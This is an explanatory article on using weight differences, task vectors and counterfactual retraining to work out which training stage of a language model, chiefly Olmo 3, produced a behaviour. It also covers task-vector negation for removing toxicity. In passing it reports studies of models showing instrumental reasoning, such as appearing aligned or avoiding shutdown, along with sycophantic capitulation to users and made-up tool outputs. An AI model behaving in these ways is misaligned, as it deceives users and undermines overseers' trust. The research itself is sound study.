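# Task vectors and weight differences as evidence of which training stage produced a behaviour

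## Training stages, checkpoints and weight differences

A large language model consists of a fixed network structure and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Developers train these models in *training stages*, each with its own data and objective. A *checkpoint* is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment. Two checkpoints of the same model have the same number of weights, so one can be subtracted from the other, number by number. The difference is the net change that training made to each weight between the two checkpoints.

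Researchers add such differences to models, subtract them, or keep only part of them, and then measure how the behaviour changes. If adding or subtracting a stage's weight difference switches a behaviour such as refusing requests on and off, it is easy to conclude that the behaviour came from that stage. This assumes that behaviour divides among the stages as exactly as the weights do, which may not be true.

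### The stages of Olmo 3

Most developers publish only a final model, so outsiders have no earlier checkpoint to subtract from it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, also publishes the intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and the data for every stage.

Training begins with *pretraining*, which adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from web pages, academic PDFs and code. Pretraining the 7-billion-weight model used 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages with the same kind of objective followed. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension to long documents used 50 billion more. The result is the *base model*. A composite mathematics score was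 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after the long-document stage. The midtraining data also contained instructions with answers and written-out chains of reasoning, which are usually associated with later stages. When the team trained on the mix with and without this material, including it improved every measure of the base model. A skill that seems to come from post-training can therefore have started to develop earlier.

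Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, went through three stages of post-training.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Like pretraining, it uses next-token prediction, but on about 2.3 million worked responses, most of them written by other models.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to one prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen reference model, usually the checkpoint from which the stage began. The Olmo team took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and the rejected ones from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. In their tests on a development checkpoint with an average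 score of 70.3, plain imitation of the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. A stage's effect on a model therefore depends on the training objective as well as the preferred text.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model without example answers. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the reference or by running code against tests. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. For Olmo 3, a second language model scored the answers to general chat prompts,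 so the name is slightly loose. The Olmo 3 team also left out the penalty, common in older recipes, that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each of these stages. For the 7-billion-weight Think model they include:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
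| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality, rated by a model) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety (composite) | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Such a table shows at which stage a score changed, without any weight arithmetic. For example, instruction following rose by 12 points during RLVR, between the DPO checkpoint and the final one. The table doesn't show whether RLVR would have had the same effect on a different starting model, or how much of the gain depended on the earlier SFT.

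The pipeline is also less linear than its usual diagram. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and then goes through its own SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. The RL-Zero models are trained with RLVR directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

### Task vectors and stage deltas

The standard definition comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ_pre for the weights of a pretrained model and θ_ft for its weights after fine-tuning on some task. The *task vector* is the difference τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. To apply it, one adds a scaled copy to a model's weights:

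θ_new = θ + λτ

Suppose a model had only three weights, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and fine-tuning moved them to (2.3, −1.0, 0.1). Then τ is (0.3, 0, −0.4). Adding τ to the original with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model by definition, so the result is not evidence of anything. With λ = 0.5 the result is (2.15, −1.0, 0.3), halfway between the two models. With λ = −1 it is (1.7, −1.0, 0.9), as far from the original as the fine-tuned model but in the opposite direction, at a point training did not reach. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing on held-out data, so the strength of an edit is usually tuned. Their method needs two models with the same architecture, and in all their experiments the models also started from the same pretrained weights.

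A *stage delta* is the weights after a training stage minus the weights just before it, in a sequential pipeline. Task vectors use the same subtraction but usually come from parallel runs off one base model, while stage deltas come from successive runs, each starting where the last one stopped. Olmo 3 provides both kinds for RLVR. An RL-Zero model minus the base model is a task vector, and the final Think model minus its DPO checkpoint is a stage delta. The two runs used different data, so the comparison is imperfect.

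The weight difference that a training run produces depends on the weights it starts from, as an invented example with one weight shows. The weight starts at 0, and each run moves it halfway to the optimal value for its objective, which is 4 for objective A and 6 for objective B. When both runs start from the base model, A's task vector is +2 and B's is +3. When B follows A, A moves the weight from 0 to 2 and B moves it from 2 to 4, so B's stage delta is only +2, even though its objective is the same.

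### A sum that always holds

Call the base weights θ₀ and the weights after SFT, DPO and RLVR θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Then

θ₃ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) + (θ₃ − θ₂)

When the stage deltas are added together, every intermediate checkpoint appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum therefore equals the total change in the weights, apart from rounding in the stored numbers. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any model, any objectives and any number of stages.

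The weight deltas from successive training stages add up to the total weight change by definition, so the fact that they do is no evidence that behaviour divides the same way. For example, suppose a model has two weights that both start at 0. Stage A sets the first to 1 and stage B sets the second to 1, so the deltas are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). If the strength of a behaviour is the product of the two weights, it is 0 at the start, 0 after stage A and 1 after stage B. Subtracting either delta from the final weights removes the behaviour completely. Each delta therefore seems to account for all of it, and the two effects add up to twice the behaviour's actual strength. Real networks multiply weights together and apply nonlinear functions through dozens of layers, so whether a given behaviour is additive has to be measured case by case.

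Subtracting the last stage's delta from the final weights returns θ₂, a checkpoint that already exists. Subtracting the middle stage's delta gives θ₁ + (θ₃ − θ₂), the SFT model's weights plus the change that RLVR made to θ₂, which no training run ever reached.

### Comparing weight changes

The usual measure of how closely two weight changes match in direction is *cosine similarity*, the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, so the vectors are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. Scaling either vector by a positive λ does not change their cosine similarity.

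Two unrelated random vectors with as many dimensions as a model has weights usually have a cosine near zero. The products summed to compute the cosine are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, so its typical size in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for a hundred dimensions and about 0.00001 for seven billion. A cosine of 0.01 between two changes to a 7-billion-weight model is therefore more than 800 times the chance value. This baseline assumes that changes are spread evenly over all directions. Real changes bunch together, so the true chance level is higher and harder to state.

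Ilharco and colleagues found that their task vectors for image classification were typically close to orthogonal, and they speculate that this is why the vectors can be added with little interference. Given the baseline, the pairs with higher cosines are more informative. The highest cosines were between tasks that involve reading digits and between two datasets of satellite images, so the directions do reflect something about the tasks. But orthogonal weight changes can still have dependent effects. The deltas (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the two-weight model are exactly orthogonal, yet the effect of each depends heavily on the other.

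Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. *Singular value decomposition* writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each scaled by a number called its singular value. Each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. For example, a weight change with rows (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) has singular values 4.0 and 0.2. Keeping only the pattern with the larger singular value gives rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which are close to the original. A matrix's *rank* is its number of non-zero singular values, but researchers also call a change low-rank when a few patterns account for almost all of it, even if the remainder is not exactly zero. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) shows that task vectors have this structure in each layer and uses it to compress them and to reduce interference when several are combined in one model.

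*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) makes the weight difference low-rank by design. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an addition BA, the product of one tall thin matrix and one short wide one. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA update has 131,072 trainable numbers. A low-rank difference is therefore an empirical finding after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after LoRA training.

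The last tool is *linear mode connectivity*. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it using the straight path (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ between two models' weights, as α goes from 0 to 1. The models are linearly connected if the loss along this path never exceeds the higher of the two endpoint losses by more than a small tolerance. The largest excess is the *loss barrier*. For example, if the endpoint losses are 2.0 and 2.1 and the loss peaks at 2.12, the barrier is 0.02. Two networks trained from different random starts might have the same endpoint losses but a peak of 7, which gives a barrier of 4.9.

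Much of the reason is that the units in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the network's function. A layer with three units, for example, has six equivalent arrangements. Separately trained networks settle on unrelated arrangements, so averaging them combines units with different roles. Fine-tuning from shared weights keeps each unit in the same position, which is why Song and Zheng treat a common pretrained start as the most important condition for connectivity.

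The Olmo 3 team ran midtraining of its 32-billion-weight model twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model scored 69.7 in mathematics, while the two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4. The team kept the averaged model as the official checkpoint, so its midtraining delta includes a gain from averaging that neither run had alone.

Connectivity only partly justifies weight arithmetic. It covers the segment between two checkpoints, but using a negative λ or removing a middle stage gives weights outside that segment. Loss is also an average over text, so a rare behaviour could appear or vanish along the path without noticeably changing the loss.

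### Why a difference might carry an objective

Even so, it is reasonable to guess at first that a weight difference carries the objective of the stage that produced it. A stage changes only the weights, so the difference contains everything the stage did to the model. The way training works also supports this guess. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, scaled by a small step size η. After a single step on the full data of a task, the task vector is exactly −η times the gradient of that task's loss at the base weights. The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, so adding the one-step task vectors of two tasks to the base model gives the same model as one step on both tasks together. Crisostomi extends this gradient reading to more realistic training under standard assumptions,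 and presents it as an explanation of where task arithmetic works and where it stops working.

Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector reaches nearly its final direction early in fine-tuning. They also found that subtracting the vector reduced performance on the target task, while subtracting a random vector of the same size had little effect.

The argument is weaker for stage deltas because its additive step requires every gradient to be taken at the same weights, and successive stages take theirs at different weights. A stage in a production pipeline also rarely trains only one task. The SFT data for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think covers mathematics, code, chat and many languages, and includes about 90,000 safety examples among its 2.3 million, all contributing to a single delta. A stage can also have effects outside its stated aims, as RLVR did. Its prompts covered mathematics,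 code, instruction following and general chat. It had no safety category, though the chat prompts may have included some unsafe requests. Yet when the team extended the stage for the 32-billion-weight model from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 and its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Subtracting that delta therefore subtracts the mathematics, the safety gain and the loss in chat quality together.

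## What it means for a training stage to be responsible for a behaviour

When researchers call a training stage responsible for a behaviour, they may mean any of three things, and each needs a different measurement.

The *onset* of a behaviour is the first checkpoint at which researchers observe it. To find the onset, they run the same test on every saved checkpoint in order.

The *removal effect* of a stage is the change in the behaviour from subtracting the stage delta from the final weights without retraining. It measures how much the finished model's behaviour depends on that delta.

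The *rerun effect* of a stage is the difference between the actual model and one trained without that stage but with all later stages run again. It measures how the stage changed the outcome of training.

The rerun effect is closest to the ordinary meaning of responsibility. Someone who says that a model's flattery comes from preference training usually means that the model wouldn't flatter without it. But the rerun effect takes the most compute of the three to measure, because every later stage has to run again. An onset needs only evaluations, and a removal effect needs a subtraction and an evaluation. Researchers may therefore be tempted to measure an onset or a removal effect and word the conclusion as if they had measured a rerun effect.

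For the last stage of a pipeline, the removal effect and the rerun effect are equal, because subtracting the stage's delta and leaving the stage out both give the checkpoint before it. For any earlier stage the two effects can differ, because without that stage the later ones would have started from a different model and might have changed it differently.

### A behaviour that needs two stages

The two-weight model from the previous section shows how far the measures can disagree. One weight, u, represents an ability, and the other, g, is a gate that controls whether the ability shows, so the strength of the behaviour is u × g. Stage 1 changes (u, g) from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and stage 2 changes it to (1, 1).

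| Measure | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | no | yes |
| Removal effect | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rerun effect | 1 or 0 | 1 |

Stage 2 alone produced the behaviour if we judge by onset, because the behaviour's strength is still 0 after stage 1. As before, the effects of removing each stage add up to twice the behaviour's strength.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives the stages shares that always add up to the whole. Each stage's share is the average of what its delta adds over every order in which the deltas could be added. If the delta of stage 1 goes in first, it adds 0 and the delta of stage 2 then adds 1. In the opposite order, the delta of stage 2 adds 0 and the delta of stage 1 then adds 1, so each stage gets half. The shares add up because the rule is defined that way, and calculating them relies on the model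 at (0, 1), which no training run produced.

The rerun effect of stage 1 depends on whether stage 2 could have built u by itself, which the table doesn't show. Suppose stage 2 trains by gradient descent on examples that favour a higher product. The update to u is then proportional to g, and the update to g is proportional to u. From (0, 0) both updates are zero and neither weight changes, so without stage 1 there is no behaviour and the rerun effect of stage 1 is 1. If the base model starts at (0.01, 0.01) instead, both updates are small but positive, the two weights grow together, and a long enough stage 2 brings the product to 1 without stage 1. The rerun effect of stage 1 is then 0. (Gradient descent from (1, 0) would also move u somewhat during stage 2, which the example ignores.) The stage deltas and the removal effects are almost the same in both cases, so weight arithmetic on the saved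 checkpoints would hardly distinguish them.

Removal can also give the stages too little credit. If the weights and stages stay the same but the behaviour appears when either weight is 1, the onset is now at stage 1. Subtracting either delta leaves the behaviour intact, so both removal effects are 0, even though training produced the behaviour. The Shapley value again gives half to each stage, so an even split can mean that both stages were necessary or that either was sufficient.

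### Following a behaviour through the checkpoints

Public checkpoints make onset fairly cheap to study. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one behaviour through 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that invite this kind of reasoning, for example hiding unwanted behaviour or only appearing to be aligned. A judge model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and the study counted scores of 0.5 or more as instrumental. The five checkpoints below show the course of the rate:

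| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 |
| RLVR, final | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 |

It is hard to name one responsible stage from these numbers. The behaviour was already present at the SFT checkpoint, the earliest in the study, so it began at or before that point. Of the stages after SFT, only DPO ended with a higher rate than it began with. The rate peaked at step 200 of RLVR, but RLVR as a whole lowered it by 26 points. Subtracting the RLVR delta recovers the DPO checkpoint and its rate of 38.2%. This comparison misses the peak, so RLVR appears only to suppress the behaviour.

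The late decline is better supported than the early peak. With 76 tasks, one changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 points. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, 13 tasks stopped drawing an instrumental response and 3 started to. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Between SFT and DPO, 18 tasks started and 8 stopped, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The split at step 200 is more uneven, 22 to 6, but that step has the highest rate of 13 intermediate checkpoints, and the rates at steps 175 and 275 were only 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final checkpoint's responses but only 55% of those at step 200. The 32-billion-weight model also declined, from 35.5% at SFT to 22.4% at the end, though Alparslan and colleagues tested no checkpoints in between.

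The study capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length before answering. If reasoning length changed during RLVR, some of the apparent decline could also come from responses cut off before they reached a plan.

Many checkpoint studies start at SFT, so they can't show whether a behaviour was present before it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether Olmo 3 checkpoints discount sources with fabricated statistics. The measure of discrimination was 0.02 after both SFT and DPO, with intervals that included zero, and only 0.06 after the last RLVR run. The weakness therefore did not originate in DPO or RLVR. But without a checkpoint from before SFT, we can't determine whether SFT taught the model to trust statistics or the model had never learned to check them.

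Onset also depends on how the behaviour is measured. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared the four public checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, on recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 at the two later checkpoints. The study also used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. SFT therefore brought the largest change on both measures, but probe accuracy was already high for a base model that failed about half the time. Pretraining may have built most of the ability and SFT may have made it usable, much as u and g come from different stages in the invented example. The paper makes no claim about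 which stage formed the representation.

### From onset to experiment

Even when a behaviour clearly first appears during one stage, that doesn't show how much of it the stage itself caused. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. They compared five training paths for this reason. Other researchers have changed the data within one stage and rerun that stage.

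Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, did this for habits that a model learns by accident during SFT. They studied Tülu 3, an open post-training pipeline from the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its SFT data combine many datasets, each with incidental patterns. For example, the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the trained model sometimes answers formally worded requests with unrequested code. To measure such a habit, the team added the triggering feature to ordinary prompts and recorded how much more often the response pattern appeared.

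Murray and colleagues then followed three habits through the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model, including one of giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits strengthened or weakened in later stages, and they could find no simple rule to predict the changes, but the habits generally did not disappear. In a separate test, adding mathematical typesetting code to questions made the model more likely to write calls to a Python module that it could not run. It then often made up the output, and its accuracy fell. This behaviour survived RLVR on mathematics, even though that stage rewards correct answers. A habit's strength in the final model is therefore a poor guide to how strongly SFT instilled it.

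The team found evidence in its data experiments that SFT was the source. Tülu 3 tends to end solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and more than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern. When the team trained models on the same examples without the phrase, the phrase never appeared, which rules out pretraining as the source.

A second experiment traced an error to something much smaller than a stage, about 250 examples in a mix of roughly 940,000. These examples teach the model to reject questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model overgeneralizes and also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples, or adding ones that accept true inventions, reduced the error. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000-prompt dataset they came from, which teaches the model to push back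 against users in general, also reduced it, so other data in the same stage had made the 250 examples' effect larger. The experiments did not include the full pipeline with reinforcement learning, so they measure only the data's effect on the SFT model, and the size of the effect after RLVR is unknown.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found the training stage at which a behaviour appeared, then tested whether that stage was responsible. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, pushed back on the correct answer with 11 different prompts, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. On their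 own, these rates suggest that DPO makes models give in to users.

Their retraining experiments support the narrower claim that DPO can raise or lower the behaviour, depending on which teacher model wrote the preferred answers. For part of the DPO data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this part alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels, with the same prompts and answers, gave a rate of 0.6%. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3, whose pairs come from a larger pool of models, slightly lowered the rate. When the team replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled from its SFT level.

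The objective also matters. Imitating only the preferred answers, as SFT would, produced less than half of the increase, while six other objectives that contrast a good answer with a bad one matched or exceeded DPO. Someone reading the DPO dataset would probably not have suspected this stage, because the data contain almost nothing that looks like the behaviour. Users make a factual correction in only 11 conversations, and the assistant doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. The behaviour's onset correctly identified the stage, but it took retraining to find out which parts of the stage mattered.

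These experiments change one stage and mostly measure the checkpoint it produces. A full rerun must also repeat every later stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studies whether one can detect a model's past exposure to particular text, did this with OLMo 2. It took a model that had received a treatment before post-training and put it through SFT, DPO and two RLVR stages, using a fixed version of the Allen Institute's code. The RLVR commands used the same flags as the originals, apart from settings such as file paths and logging. Even so, part of the final stage ran on different graphics cards from the rest. Few pipelines are documented well enough for a full rerun, and few outsiders have the computing power.

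Published branches that skip some stages can partly substitute for retraining a model without them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, including four RL-Zero models, which are the closest published evidence of what RLVR would do without SFT and DPO. But three of the four were trained on a single domain, such as mathematics or code, so a difference from the Think model could come from the missing stages or from the training prompts.

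### Estimating the rerun effect without retraining

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the rerun effect from a record of the original training run. They define it with the *potential outcomes* framework, which statisticians use for questions such as whether a treatment helped a patient. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the causal effect is the difference between them. Only one outcome happens, so statisticians have to estimate the other.

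Here the treatment is a training stage, defined as a set of update steps. In the actual run all the steps happen. In the counterfactual run the model skips the steps in the stage and performs all the others as usual, computing each gradient at whatever weights it has then reached. If γ is a measure of behaviour on some input, such as the log-probability of the right label, then

effect of the stage = γ(actual final weights) − γ(counterfactual final weights)

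This is the rerun effect, but we also have to decide what happens to training state other than the weights, such as a learning rate that falls on a schedule, when a stage is removed. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models to check their estimates, they reset this state at the start of each later stage, as a developer would, but let the schedule continue when they skipped single steps within a run.

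The method begins with a single step and asks what would have happened to the final weights if training had skipped it. Right after the step the answer is exact, because the difference is simply the update itself. The work lies in carrying this difference forward through all later steps. Zhang and colleagues assume stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running total v of recent gradients, called the velocity, and moves the weights by −η times v. Write Δθ and Δv for the differences between the actual and the counterfactual run. One later step changes them approximately to

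Δv′ = (H + cI)Δθ + μΔv

Δθ′ = Δθ − ηΔv′

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights change. μ sets how much of the old velocity remains, c is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of every weight towards zero), and I is the identity matrix. The *propagator matrix* combines both lines into one multiplication. Applying the propagators of all later steps to the difference gives the difference at the end of training.

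With one weight and no momentum or weight decay, the propagator is the number 1 − ηH. In the previous section's one-weight example, each run moved the weight halfway to its target, so any difference in the starting point halves and the propagator is 0.5. Stage A moved the weight from 0 to 2, and stage B moved it from 2 to 4. The propagator predicts that A's change of 2 shrinks to 1 by the end of B. Running B without A confirms this, because the weight then goes from 0 to 3 and ends 1 lower. Subtracting A's delta from the final weight gives 2, which is lower than the 3 that B reaches without A.

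Subtracting a stage delta gives the weights that training would have reached if every later update had stayed the same. This amounts to a propagator of 1, which assumes that later updates don't depend on the weights they start from. The more strongly they do depend on those weights, the less reliable the removal effect is as an estimate of the rerun effect. The checkpoints saved at the stage boundaries don't show how strong that dependence is.

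The method takes the dot product of the propagated difference and the gradient of γ at the final weights to estimate how much a small change in the weights changes the behaviour. The sum of these estimates over all the steps in a stage is the stage's *accountability attribution score*, or AA-Score. The propagated differences don't depend on the test input, so researchers can calculate them once and reuse them for any behaviour whose gradient they can compute.

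Adding up the effects of single steps can underestimate the effect of a whole stage. Suppose a stage has two steps, each moving a weight halfway to 4, from 0 to 2 to 3. Without the stage the weight would stay at 0, so the stage's true effect is 3. But skipping either step leaves the weight at 2, so each step has an effect of 1 and the sum is 2. With ten such steps the true effect is 3.996 and the sum is 0.04, because the other nine steps make up for any one that is missing. The AA-Score also adds up single-step effects, so it could badly underestimate a long stage that trains close to convergence. The paper's proof of an error bound adds a stage's updates together unchanged until the stage ends, so strictly it covers a slightly different quantity from the score as defined.

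#### How accurate the estimates are

The simplest test checked the score against a planted cause on a very small scale. The team trained a small network on 100 images of handwritten digits that included no fours, and inserted a single four at step 30. By this score, that step helped most with recognizing fours and had a slightly negative effect on nines, which look similar.

The team looked for the source of *spurious correlations*, features that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it, in two larger experiments. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blonde hair correlates with gender. They trained an image classifier to detect blonde hair, divided the run into ten stages, and scored each stage by its effect on how well the model predicted gender. They then retrained without selected stages. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood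 of the gender label by 0.113, or its geometric mean probability by roughly 11%. Skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised the log-likelihood by 0.086, or the probability by about 9%. The opposite signs matter because skipping any part of training might lower every likelihood.

They repeated the experiment with a Gemma 3 language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, a task in which words for a demographic group, such as "Christian", correlate with the toxicity label. Eight of the ten stages had a positive score for predicting the group, and two had a negative score. Skipping the three highest-scoring stages lowered the likelihood of the group label, and skipping the two with negative scores raised it.

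For a quantitative check, the team trained models in three stages with different data, retrained them without each stage in turn, and correlated the estimated effects with the actual ones across test examples:

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays (enlarged heart) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

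These are good results for an estimate that needs no retraining, and they beat DVEmb, an earlier method for tracing the influence of single training examples, on most of the nine entries. But correlations ignore scale, so they don't test whether the score gets the sizes of effects right, which is necessary for ranking stages by responsibility. If the score gave every effect of stage 1 at a tenth of its true size, the correlation for stage 1 would be unchanged, but a comparison between stage 1 and stage 3 would be badly wrong.

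The error bound grows with the square of the stage's total weight change and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Estimates should therefore be most accurate for short, late stages. The last stage needs no estimate, because the checkpoint before it gives the exact answer. Estimation is hardest for an early stage with a lot of training after it, which is also where people most often disagree about the origin of a behaviour.

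Several obstacles make this method hard to apply to a pipeline like that of Olmo 3. The propagator has two rows and two columns for every weight, so for 7 billion weights it would have about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each layer separately, which ignores effects between layers, and they leave open whether the method works for large models. The largest language model in their scaling tests had 410 million weights, of which they trained fewer than 800,000 through LoRA. The equations are for gradient descent with momentum, while developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that also rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. The method also needs gradients and optimizer states from throughout the run, so checkpoints saved every few hundred steps would allow only a rough reconstruction.

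Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that doesn't arise in the experiments, which all train classifiers on fixed data. In RLVR, the model generates its own training text, so without the SFT stage it would have produced different answers and received different rewards. The later updates would then have used different data as well as different weights. A propagator calculated from the recorded batches misses this change in the data because it holds the answers fixed.

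## Subtracting a weight difference to remove a behaviour

Estimating a rerun effect takes detailed training records, but subtracting one set of weights from another takes seconds, and anyone who has both sets can do it. *Negation* means subtracting a scaled weight difference from a model to weaken what the difference encodes. It usually has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour.
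2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights, which gives the task vector τ.
3. Compute θ − λτ for several values of λ, where θ stands for the original weights, and choose one of them on validation data.
4. Measure how often the edited model shows the behaviour, and how well it does on control tasks that the edit should leave alone.

The fine-tuned copy shows more of the unwanted behaviour than the original, and its only use is to supply a direction.

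### Toxic text and image classification

Ilharco and colleagues used negation to make GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, less toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Each model then wrote 1,000 texts after the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", and a classifier counted the toxic ones. The control was *perplexity* on Wikipedia articles, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The team used the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original's. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

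| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make toxic comments less probable, removed all toxic output, but the model's perplexity on the control task was above ten billion, which means it could no longer produce language. Gradient ascent would have looked like the best method if only toxicity had been measured.

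Negation worked less well on smaller models. GPT-2 Small produced 37 toxic texts in 1,000 before negation and 25 after, a difference that could be due to chance.

The team also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on eight classification tasks. They used ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, as the control, and set λ to the highest value up to 1 that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but lowered average accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%.

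Negation lowered accuracy most on the tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning improves a task only slightly, the task vector and its opposite both give a less clear direction. They list as a limitation that behaviours a model already shows strongly are harder to remove this way. People often want to know the origin of such behaviours.

### Damage to other abilities

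The choice of control task affects how selective negation appears. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured ordinary negation as a baseline for their own method. Over 32 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the removed task fell from 58.3% to 28.2%. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 71.5% to 70.0%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 77.0% to 63.5%. If ImageNet had been the only control, the edit would have seemed to do almost no damage to other tasks. Park and Cho fixed λ at 1, the top of the range that Ilharco and colleagues searched, so tuning λ might have reduced the damage.

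Robot control is a harder test because a small error early in a movement can ruin the rest of it. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, the team subtracted the task vector of a copy fine-tuned on that skill alone, then tested all ten skills.

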